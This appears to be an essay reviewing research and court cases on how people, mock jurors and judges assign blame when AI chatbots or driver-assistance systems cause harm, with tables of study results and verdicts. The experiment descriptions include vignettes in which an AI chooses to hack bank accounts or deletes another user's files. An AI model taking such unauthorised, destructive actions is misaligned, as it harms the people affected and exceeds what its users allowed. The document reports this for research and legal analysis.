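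Converting Study 2's average ratings into shares of the total makes the two results easier to reconcile. The AI's share rises from 12.6% to 14.8%, while the company's falls slightly, from 30.0% to 29.6%, even though people rated the company as more at fault. A company's share of the blame can therefore fall without anyone becoming more lenient towards it. The change in Study 3 was larger, so the arithmetic may not explain all of it.

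Joo's experiments are fairly good evidence that people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, but only weak evidence that this protects the company. Participants assigned only a tenth of the responsibility even to Tony, an AI described as having awareness and a hobby. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when few participants would have had a long conversation with an AI.

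### When the AI chooses how to do it

A user can ask for something harmful, or ask for something innocent and get a harmful result. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how much this matters with stories in which an AI made money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI and its user separately on blame, from 0 to 100:

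| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had decided on the hacking. When the AI had chosen the means, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. Participants still gave the user who had asked only for money a rating of 50, perhaps because they thought that user should have been more careful.

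The researchers then swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed, participants gave the human a blame rating of about 87 and the AI 57. An AI that followed the same order from a human received only 47. Participants may have thought that a person can refuse an order and an AI can't. They also blamed humans more than AIs for choosing to hack without being told to. A human who chose hacking after an AI had asked only for money received about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same choice.

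Another experiment added the AI's developer, who had either skipped safety tests or ignored the results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses and judged the user less harshly than before, especially when the user's request had been innocent. Their judgments of the AI hardly changed. People seem to blame the user less when they can see that another human contributed. But this developer had clearly behaved badly, so the experiment doesn't show that mentioning a careful developer would have the same effect.

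Describing the AI in more detail also reduced blame for the user who had asked only for money. It fell from 50 to 28 when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate program that carried it out. Blame for the user who had ordered the hacking changed little. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over however many parts a story contains, even when they rate each one separately.

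Ruth resembles the user who made an innocent request, since she asked for help and got a wrong answer. But the AI in the hacking stories emptied the accounts itself, while Ruth's chatbot only gave advice, and she acted on it by going to bed. The people who lost money in the stories were also strangers to the user. When the user is both the victim and the last person to act, observers might sympathize with her more or blame her more, and these stories can't show which.

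### A chatbot therapist and a driving assistant

*Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) used a story closer to the lawsuits. In it, a clinician recommends a mental health service to a patient, who harms herself a few hours after using it. The service was a chatbot for some of the 298 participants and a human helpline worker for others. The story described the chatbot or worker as caring, scripted or uncaring.

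Participants blamed the chatbot and the human helpline worker about equally, whatever the level of care. When the helpline worker was uncaring, participants blamed him much more than the person who had trained him, but they blamed the chatbot and its designer about equally at every level of care. Perhaps they saw the designer's decisions in everything the chatbot did, whereas a trained human can ignore his training.

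Participants also thought the scripted or uncaring human could have foreseen the harm better than the chatbot could, but they didn't blame him more. The Path Model doesn't easily explain this, since harm is harder to prevent when you can't foresee it. Some participants may have blamed the chatbot as a stand-in for its designer. Others refused to blame it at all, and one wrote that a computer program without emotions couldn't be culpable.

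People don't always treat a chatbot and its makers as one. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which examined how chatbots should apologise for mistakes, distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company. People seem to agree more about who is to blame when the problem is on an ordinary website. Earlier research reviewed in *The Siren Song of LLMs* found that users who spot a manipulative design on a website overwhelmingly blame the company or its designers.

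Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient was to blame, because the subject was sensitive, but some participants brought her up anyway when they explained their ratings. About 24% of the explanations mentioned her own action when the therapist had been caring, compared with 4% when it had been uncaring. This suggests that people turn their attention to the victim when they can find nothing wrong with the service, though not necessarily to blame her. Many who mentioned her action seem to have meant that nobody could have prevented what happened.

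A driving assistant is a useful comparison because it only warns the driver. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver whose AI assistant was either on or off, then rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, participants rated the assistant 47 points more responsible if it had been on, and the driver 28 points less responsible. They still rated the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant.

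Participants gave the assistant more credit than blame. When the driver avoided a crash, having the assistant on raised its rating by 137 points, to about the same level as the driver's. It didn't matter whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated the steering wheel, so a human voice can't explain the effect.

Most participants called the assistant a tool but still gave it some of the responsibility, so believing that an assistant is a tool doesn't determine whom people will blame. In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers removed any mention of AI from the story, and turning the warning device on no longer made a significant difference. The driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points, though, not far from the original 28. The label "AI" therefore seems to make people assign more responsibility to a device, but the evidence that it makes them assign less to the driver is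 weaker.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the kind of story people are asked to judge. Researchers who study robots often use moral dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save four. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. A dilemma brings out that difference because somebody deliberately chooses one harm over another. Ruth's chatbot made no such choice, so her case is closer to an accident, and results from dilemmas may not apply to it.

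The stories also differ in who behaves badly. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, in which participants blamed whoever had violated a norm, to much the same degree whether it was a human or a machine. A story about a careless driver and one about a faulty car could therefore give opposite results even if people apply the same rule to both. This can't explain everything, because Carro and Lagnado's participants judged a human more harshly than an AI for the same hacking.

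The results also depend on how researchers ask about blame. If participants must divide a fixed total, more blame for one party always means less for the others. If they rate each party separately, blame can still move between parties, as it did when Carro and Lagnado added a developer, but it doesn't have to. A finding that people "shift" blame from a company to its AI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which question they were asked.

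An average can also hide a split between people who blame the AI and people who don't. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 participants across three studies about algorithms that made harmful decisions. The best predictor of how much people blamed the AI was whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. People who thought it didn't make sense gave the AI no blame, while the rest blamed it as much as they blamed the humans. Joo's results fit this pattern. In Study 3, people who read about the AI without a personality gave it 6% of the blame on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points, as we would expect if most people gave it almost nothing and a few gave it a lot.

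Lima and colleagues also tested whether making AI systems explain their decisions, a common proposal for holding humans accountable, affects blame. Simple explanations had no effect. When an explanation was openly discriminatory, for instance by mentioning race or gender, people put more blame on the developer and the user, but no more on the AI.

Blaming an AI leaves open who should compensate the victim, since the AI has no money. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?*, Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2023) asked 572 people how much the user and the developer should pay in 37 stories. Participants expected both to pay, and the developer to pay more. The user in these stories is generally someone operating a machine that may hurt others, so the results are a poor guide to what people think an injured user like Ruth should have to bear.

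### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over the system. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car protects the people inside by crumpling and absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it much worse by shutting off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble started and had decided not to shut down the reactor. Early news coverage still concentrated on human error. Elish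 accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects to an account that leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the driver two years later.

Unlike these operators, chatbot users aren't trained employees, and they are often the ones who get hurt. But they too can seem to have more control than they do. Ruth typed the question, so the conversation looks like her doing, although she couldn't see most of what shaped the answer. Some of Eom and colleagues' interviewees were in a similar position when developers blamed them for content they hadn't asked for.

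Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. The experiments support it only in part. Longin and colleagues' participants held the driver much more responsible than the assistant, but the driver was steering, so that may have been fair. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI more than the user who had made an innocent request, so people evidently don't always blame the nearest human.

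People who first blame the AI may then shift the blame to someone else, because an AI can't pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines who mock jurors blame instead.

### Should people blame the company?

The experiments describe how people assign blame, but not how they should. In the philosophy paper *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (*Topoi*, 2026), Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that AI companies are morally responsible for foreseeable harm from their chatbots. They start from the idea that talking to a chatbot is a kind of make-believe. People cry over novels without thinking the characters are real, and someone can likewise love or obey a chatbot while knowing it is a program.

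If chatbots are a kind of fiction, we can compare their makers with other creators. Readers linked Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* to suicides among young men, but Goethe couldn't watch people read it or change the copies they had bought. A video game company can see some of what players do and release updates. A chatbot company has less control over the story, because each user helps write it, but it can monitor individual conversations as they happen and change the chatbot at any time.

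The paper uses a minimal standard of responsibility, under which someone is responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to reduce the risk. A company can't predict every sentence its chatbot will produce, but it can see that some users become dependent or talk about suicide. It can then add safeguards, or withdraw the product if they don't work. In the Path Model's terms, the company didn't intend the harm, but it had a duty and some capacity to prevent it.

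The argument depends on what a company could monitor, so it still applies to a company that chooses not to. But monitoring has drawbacks. Automated systems miss sarcasm and context, as Voinea and colleagues acknowledge, and people confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody is listening. The argument is also weaker for a developer that lets anyone download its model, because the developer can't monitor or update the copies. It applies better to the deployer that runs the chatbot.

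Competent users seem to meet the same standard. A healthy adult who has read that a chatbot makes mistakes can foresee that some of its medical advice will be wrong, and can check it. Users also steer the conversation and decide what to do afterwards, so they have more control over the final step than any company does. Treating them as blameless would mean treating them like children, which many companion users already resent. Voinea and colleagues concede that most users can probably keep the fiction separate from their lives, but answer that companies deliberately make this harder with chatbots that remember past conversations, flatter users and say they missed them. This is a good answer for someone who has grown attached to a companion over months, but a weaker one for someone who asks a single question about a drug dose and ignores a clear warning.

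A user's responsibility should depend partly on what they knew. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition of responsibility, and ordinary people seem to follow a similar rule. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* found in three experiments that people saw someone with relevant knowledge as more of a cause than an ignorant person who did the same thing. Participants could more easily imagine how the knowledgeable person might have prevented the outcome. If Ruth were a retired nurse, people would probably blame her more for ignoring a swollen calf after a night on a coach.

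The same reasoning counts against the company, because it can find out how often its chatbot gets such questions wrong and Ruth can't. A user's responsibility also needn't reduce the company's. If a retired nurse ignored the swelling, she would have made a mistake, but the company would still have released a chatbot that didn't ask about travel.

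## How jurors assign fault when AI is involved

In a US civil trial, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge uses those percentages to work out how much each party pays. Jurors can't assign a share to an AI because it isn't a legal person, so a juror who thinks the chatbot itself was at fault has to blame someone else.

No jury has yet assigned fault in a chatbot case. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court records and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. No such verdict seems to have followed by early December. Eight states and several private plaintiffs filed new suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), but so far these are only complaints. The evidence about jurors therefore comes from mock trials and from real verdicts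 about other technology.

### How percentages become money

Suppose someone loses $100,000 and sues two defendants for negligence. The jurors decide whether each party failed to take reasonable care and whether this caused a foreseeable harm. They then divide the fault among everyone involved, including the victim. States have different rules about what happens when the victim is partly at fault:

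- **Comparative negligence**, as in California, deducts the victim's share. A victim who is 20% at fault can recover $80,000.
- **Contributory negligence**, as in Maryland, gives nothing to a victim with any fault at all.
- **A 50% bar**, as in Tennessee, deducts the victim's share up to 49% and gives nothing from 50% upwards. Some other states set the bar at 51%.

States also differ on what each defendant has to pay:

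- **Several liability** makes each defendant pay only its own share, even if the other defendant has no money.
- **Joint and several liability** lets the victim collect everything they are owed from any defendant who is at fault. If the victim and a rich company are each 1% at fault and a penniless defendant is 98% at fault, the company may have to pay $99,000.
- **A threshold version**, as in Texas, applies joint and several liability only to a defendant who bears most of the fault.

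Under some of these rules, a small increase in the victim's share of fault can eliminate their compensation. With a 50% bar, a victim with $100,000 in damages recovers $51,000 if found 49% at fault, but nothing if found 50% at fault.

### Four invented cases

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, in which someone accidentally lost $100,000 and sued both the user and the deployer of a generative AI:

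- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan used AI and other software to clone an influencer's voice, then posted recordings in which she seemed to have been kidnapped. A scammer played one to her husband, who paid a ransom without phoning her.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man asked a friend for a diet. The friend gave him one from an AI, including its warning that people with kidney conditions should see a doctor first, and suggested fasting as well. The man knew he had a kidney condition but ignored the warning, and the fasting put him in hospital.
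- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI. The company trained its model on the text, other users got the model to reproduce long passages, and the author lost a book deal.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner told an AI to fix his slow website. It deleted files belonging to a neighbour, who shared the server and had ignored advice to back them up.

The deployer's product clearly contributed to the loss in the manuscript and data cases. In the other two cases, the evidence suggested that it had not. For example, the hospitalised man's doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe.

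Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. They then divided the fault three times:

1. among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI;
2. among the victim, the deployer and the user, after learning that an AI can't bear fault;
3. among the same three parties, after learning how their percentages would turn into money.

In the first round, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did this much more often in the manuscript and data cases (40% and 37% of the time) than in the kidnapping and diet cases (16% and 10%).

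Participants also had different ideas about how the AI related to the company behind it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company hadn't been directly involved. Another gave the AI 35%, but said the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

### Where the AI's share went

In the manuscript case, one participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who had used the AI, and 15% to the AI. After learning that the AI couldn't bear fault, the participant changed the shares to 25% for the author, 30% for the deployer, and 45% for the editor. The author's share rose by 15 percentage points, equal to the AI's original share, while the deployer's share fell.

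Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that is first given to an AI but then moves to the victim or user instead of the deployer. They measured it against two views of where the AI's share should have gone.

On one view, the deployer should bear all of the AI's share of the fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. In a Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. In the manuscript case, this approach would assign 10% of the fault to the author, 55% to the deployer and 35% to the editor.

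On the other view, the remaining parties' shares should grow but stay in the same proportion to one another. Courts often do this when one defendant can't pay. In a California case, the remaining defendants' shares of 10% and 40% became 20% and 80%. By the same method, the shares in the manuscript would become about 12%, 47% and 41%.

Let *V* and *U* be the victim's and user's original shares, *A* the AI's share, and *V*′ and *U*′ the new shares of the victim and user. The two measures are:

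Absolute leakage = (*V*′ − *V*) + (*U*′ − *U*)

Proportional leakage = [*V*′ − 100*V* ÷ (100 − *A*)] + [*U*′ − 100*U* ÷ (100 − *A*)]

In the manuscript example, absolute leakage is (25 − 10) + (45 − 35) = 25 percentage points. Proportional leakage is (25 − 11.8) + (45 − 41.2), or about 17 points.

Participants blamed the AI in 97 of the 389 usable judgments. The researchers ignored very small changes, and counted the rest as follows:

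| Measure | Judgments | Leaked to victim only | To user only | To both | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | 97 | 23 | 31 | 17 | 71 (73%) |
| Proportional | 95 | 10 | 13 | 3 | 26 (27%) |

(Two participants had given the AI 100% of the fault, which left no proportions to preserve.)

The 73% figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share. Another participant started with the same shares in the manuscript case and changed them to 12%, 47% and 41%, explaining that the people and the company should share the AI's part. That counts as absolute leakage, although the participant's view of the three parties hadn't changed. The 27% figure is better evidence that people judge the victim or user more harshly when they can no longer blame the AI. It amounts to 26 of all 389 judgments, or about 7%. In a few of these, participants may just have had second thoughts, though they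 could see their earlier answers.

Even a rare leak can be expensive for the victim. The table shows what the author could recover if the deployer absorbed the AI's share, and what he could recover after the leak:

| Rules | No leak, both can pay | No leak, user can't pay | Leak, both can pay | Leak, user can't pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $90,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
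| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability from 51% | $90,000 | $90,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% bar, several liability | $90,000 | $55,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence, several liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The leak harms the author most under the 51% threshold when the editor has no money. It lowers the deployer's share of fault from 55% to 30%, so the deployer no longer has to cover the editor's share, and the author loses $60,000. Under contributory negligence, the leak makes no difference because the participant had already found the author slightly at fault, which bars any recovery.

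### Does it matter how much mind jurors see in AI?

If people's beliefs about AI affect whom they blame, jurors who think AI has more of a mind should assign it more fault. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues asked participants at the end of the study to rate, from 0 to 100, how capable the AI systems they used in their own lives were of planning, controlling themselves, feeling pain and feeling pleasure.

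The ratings barely predicted how much fault participants had given the AI. The correlation was 0.12 for agency (95% CI −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (95% CI −0.04 to 0.26), so there may be no relationship, and a moderate or strong one is unlikely. This counts against the idea that a juror's general picture of AI determines whom they will blame.

The measures were imperfect, but better ones probably wouldn't change the result much. Answers to the two questions about agency were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.60), but the usual correction for this would raise the correlation only to about 0.15. Two-thirds of participants gave 0 for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation to study.

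Joo did find that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more. But Joo asked about the AI in each story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about AI systems in general. Someone may doubt that ChatGPT can plan anything and still think the AI in the data case acted on its own. Jurors' beliefs about the particular system, including how independent they think it is of its maker, may therefore matter more than their beliefs about AI in general. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't ask whether participants saw AI as a tool, a friend or an oracle, and nobody in the four cases had confided in a chatbot.

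Participants' views of the humans and the company were more informative. They had answered questions from the Path Model of Blame about each party. In the second round, the party that the model ranked higher received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% when the researchers randomly shuffled the shares of fault. The model was much worse at predicting when two parties would receive similar shares.

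### Do jurors adjust the percentages to change the money?

A juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault will get nothing might choose 49% instead. One participant did that in the data case and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share of the fault for the manuscript leak from 10% to 51%, the threshold at which the deployer must cover the user's share. This participant now assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though nothing in the case suggested this.

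Participants rarely changed their judgments enough to cross a threshold. Among those who learned about a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only about comparative negligence and several liability. None of the four threshold rules had a significant effect on its own. Together, they increased the share of judgments on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). People who crossed a threshold and explained why usually gave a new argument about the facts, and none mentioned the money.

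Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when a deployer and a user of generative AI carelessly cause harm together. Victims could then collect from the deployer when blame had shifted to a user with no money. The proposal wouldn't help when all of the shifted blame went to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 judgments. It would also cost small AI companies more, which Nguyen and colleagues accept.

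Nguyen and colleagues expect that jurors wouldn't invent fault just to make a rich company pay. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it didn't tell participants who could pay, and real jurors can guess that an AI company has more money than somebody's neighbour. The results for the 51% threshold are also compatible with an increase of up to 15 percentage points. Best and Donohue's 2012 study of real verdicts, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim's share of fault above 50% than juries in states without one. This suggests that some real jurors do adjust their figures, though those states may differ in other ways.

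The deployer won't always be able to pay damages. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). When a deployer can't pay, joint and several liability helps the victim only if another defendant is also at fault and can pay.

### When the victim is also the user

In all four invented cases, the victim and the user were different people. The same is true in at least one pending lawsuit, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, while OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what he planned. But in most lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, the user was the person who died.

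Leakage could be even more costly in those cases, because any blame that moves to the user also reduces the victim's compensation. Suppose the author in the manuscript case had uploaded the novel himself, and a juror assigned him the editor's share of fault as well as his own. Without leakage, he would be 45% at fault and could recover $55,000, with or without a 50% bar. With leakage, he would be 70% at fault and could recover $30,000 without a 50% bar, or nothing with one. Joint and several liability wouldn't help him, because the deployer would be the only defendant.

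Jurors may not reason like this. They might be kinder to someone who was hurt by the answer to their own question than to an editor who was careless with a friend's novel. They might also be reluctant to assign any fault to a child or a seriously ill adult.

The diet case is the closest to Ruth's, although the man got the AI's advice through a friend. Participants put 64% of the fault on him on average, more than the 50% the researchers aimed for, so he would recover nothing under a 50% bar. Ruth's chatbot gave her no warning to ignore, so a jury would have less reason to blame her, but a company could still argue that she should have checked the answer. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* predicts that comparative fault will remain a strong defence for AI developers, particularly against users who deliberately bypass a model's safeguards.

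The participants also differed from a real jury. They all had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed at least 100 studies on Prolific. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient or good at reading instructions. Each read a one-paragraph account and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for days or weeks and then have to persuade one another. Someone who blames the AI might change their mind once another juror asks who programmed it.

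### The Tesla verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, and that Tesla's share is $42.6 million. McGee wasn't a defendant and won't pay his share. If Tesla had been jointly and severally liable, the victims could have sought the whole $129 million from the company.

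Jurors couldn't assign Autopilot its own share of the fault. Some may have blamed the software and assigned that fault to Tesla, while others may have decided that McGee shouldn't have trusted it, but there is no way to tell from the percentages. The percentages do fit the results of the driving experiment by Longin and colleagues, whose participants also held the driver more responsible than the AI assistant.

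The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. The damages based on Tesla's share of the fault were therefore less than a fifth of what the jury ordered it to pay. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement capped its total payment at $172 million, which the plaintiffs disputed. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors divided only compensatory damages, so their results don't cover punitive damages, which can be the largest part of an award.

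In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending that July, when business groups filed a brief supporting it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

### The social media verdict

In the social media case, as in most chatbot death cases, the victim was also the user. Kaley, whom the court papers call K.G.M., had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since she was a small child, and sued over her depression and anxiety. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta has to pay 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's YouTube has to pay $1.8 million.

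Before assigning percentages, the jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether this was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors (Superior Court of California, *Verdict Form*, 2026). The questions about cause and foresight resemble the ones in the Path Model. Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that the jurors took more than 40 hours over nine days to answer the questions and decide on compensation.

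The companies' shares add up to 100%, so Kaley's award wasn't reduced for any fault of hers. That may encourage families who are suing chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers. The result is less relevant to cases involving adults, since jurors who think a small child had no chance of resisting an app can easily think a 40-year-old should have closed it. The claim was also about features that Meta and Google designed, and neither app talked to Kaley like a friend or gave her medical advice.

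The trial judge refused to overturn this verdict too, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. It remains the only verdict in the Los Angeles series of test cases. Settlements ended the second trial during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Because companies can settle the cases they expect to lose badly, the few verdicts may not be typical of how juries would decide the rest.

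### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Researchers have also asked mock jurors to judge doctors who use AI. These experiments show how jurors react when someone follows or rejects an AI's advice. They are weak evidence of how jurors would treat a chatbot's user, because the person on trial is a professional and the patient never uses the AI.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 Americans read about a doctor who received a treatment recommendation from an AI and either accepted or rejected it. The patient came to harm in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with another 1,202 Americans and got much the same results. In the story, a woman with ovarian cancer received either the standard dose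 of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision:

| What the patient received | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. These participants judged a doctor who followed unusual advice from an AI about as reasonable as one who rejected it, although lawyers had worried that doctors would risk liability by following such advice.

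The effect is modest, and the average rating was above the midpoint in every group. The AI's recommendation made less difference in Germany, where 1,358 laypeople gave doctors who prescribed the nonstandard dose almost the same rating whether or not the AI had recommended it. All the ratings concern a single story. The researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants because they dropped out or failed the attention checks.

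AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* covers an experiment in which two groups, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had flagged the scan as abnormal.

The order of work also seems to affect blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment with 282 people that used two versions of the brain-bleed case. The radiologist missed the bleed in both. When he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, nearly 75% of participants decided that he had failed in his duty to the patient. The figure fell to 53% when he had also looked at the scan before the AI flagged it. Reading the scan independently apparently made him seem more careful.

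Michael Bernstein, who worked on this research, suggested to AJMC (2026) that people may blame a radiologist more for contradicting AI because they have unrealistically high expectations of it. That would be an oracle belief held by the juror instead of the user. The earlier radiology experiment offers some support, because participants judged the radiologist less harshly for disagreeing with the AI when they knew how often it made mistakes. Unlike Nguyen and colleagues' questions about minds, this information was about how reliable the particular AI in the case was, and it did affect blame.

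The same information might work against someone like Ruth. Jurors who know that an AI is often wrong see a doctor who overruled it as more sensible, but they may see a user who trusted it as more careless. They could also blame the deployer more, since it presumably knew the error rate and Ruth didn't. Nobody seems to have tested whether jurors would blame the user or the deployer more.

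## What courts say a user should have understood

Before jurors divide fault, a judge decides which claims they may hear. Several legal tests depend on what an ordinary person would have believed. If the judge decides that no reasonable user would have trusted a chatbot's answer, the case can end without a trial.

Five rules matter most in the chatbot cases, though the details vary from place to place:

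| Rule | What the court has to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Consumer expectations test | Was the product as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way? |
| Duty to warn | Did the company warn people about a danger that it should have known about and they might not have recognised? |
| Foreseeable misuse | Should the company have expected people to use the product this way, even against its instructions? |
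| The user's own fault | Did the user take as much care as a reasonable person in the same position? |
| Reasonable reader | Would a reasonable reader have taken the words as a statement of fact? |

Each side in a lawsuit usually needs the court to accept that it was reasonable, or unreasonable, for the user to see the chatbot as a tool, a friend or an oracle, though judges don't use those terms.

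### A passenger who trusted an airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the reply linked to a page with the airline's rule that it gives no such discount after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline to ask how big the discount would be, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay.

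In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the chatbot's misleading answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers found Moffatt's reliance reasonable, noting that the airline hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot.

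Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and described the chatbot as "just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars for the fares, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

Rivers saw the chatbot as the airline's tool, not the passenger's. That made it reasonable for Moffatt to treat it as an authority, at least on refund rules, which the airline should know better than anyone. The same reasoning would help Ruth less, because the company behind her chatbot has no special knowledge of her leg.

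The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without supplying a copy. Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few passengers would have heard that chatbots make things up. A tribunal today might expect a passenger to be a little more suspicious.

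### A journalist who had his doubts

A chatbot can also harm someone who has never used it. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes how the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

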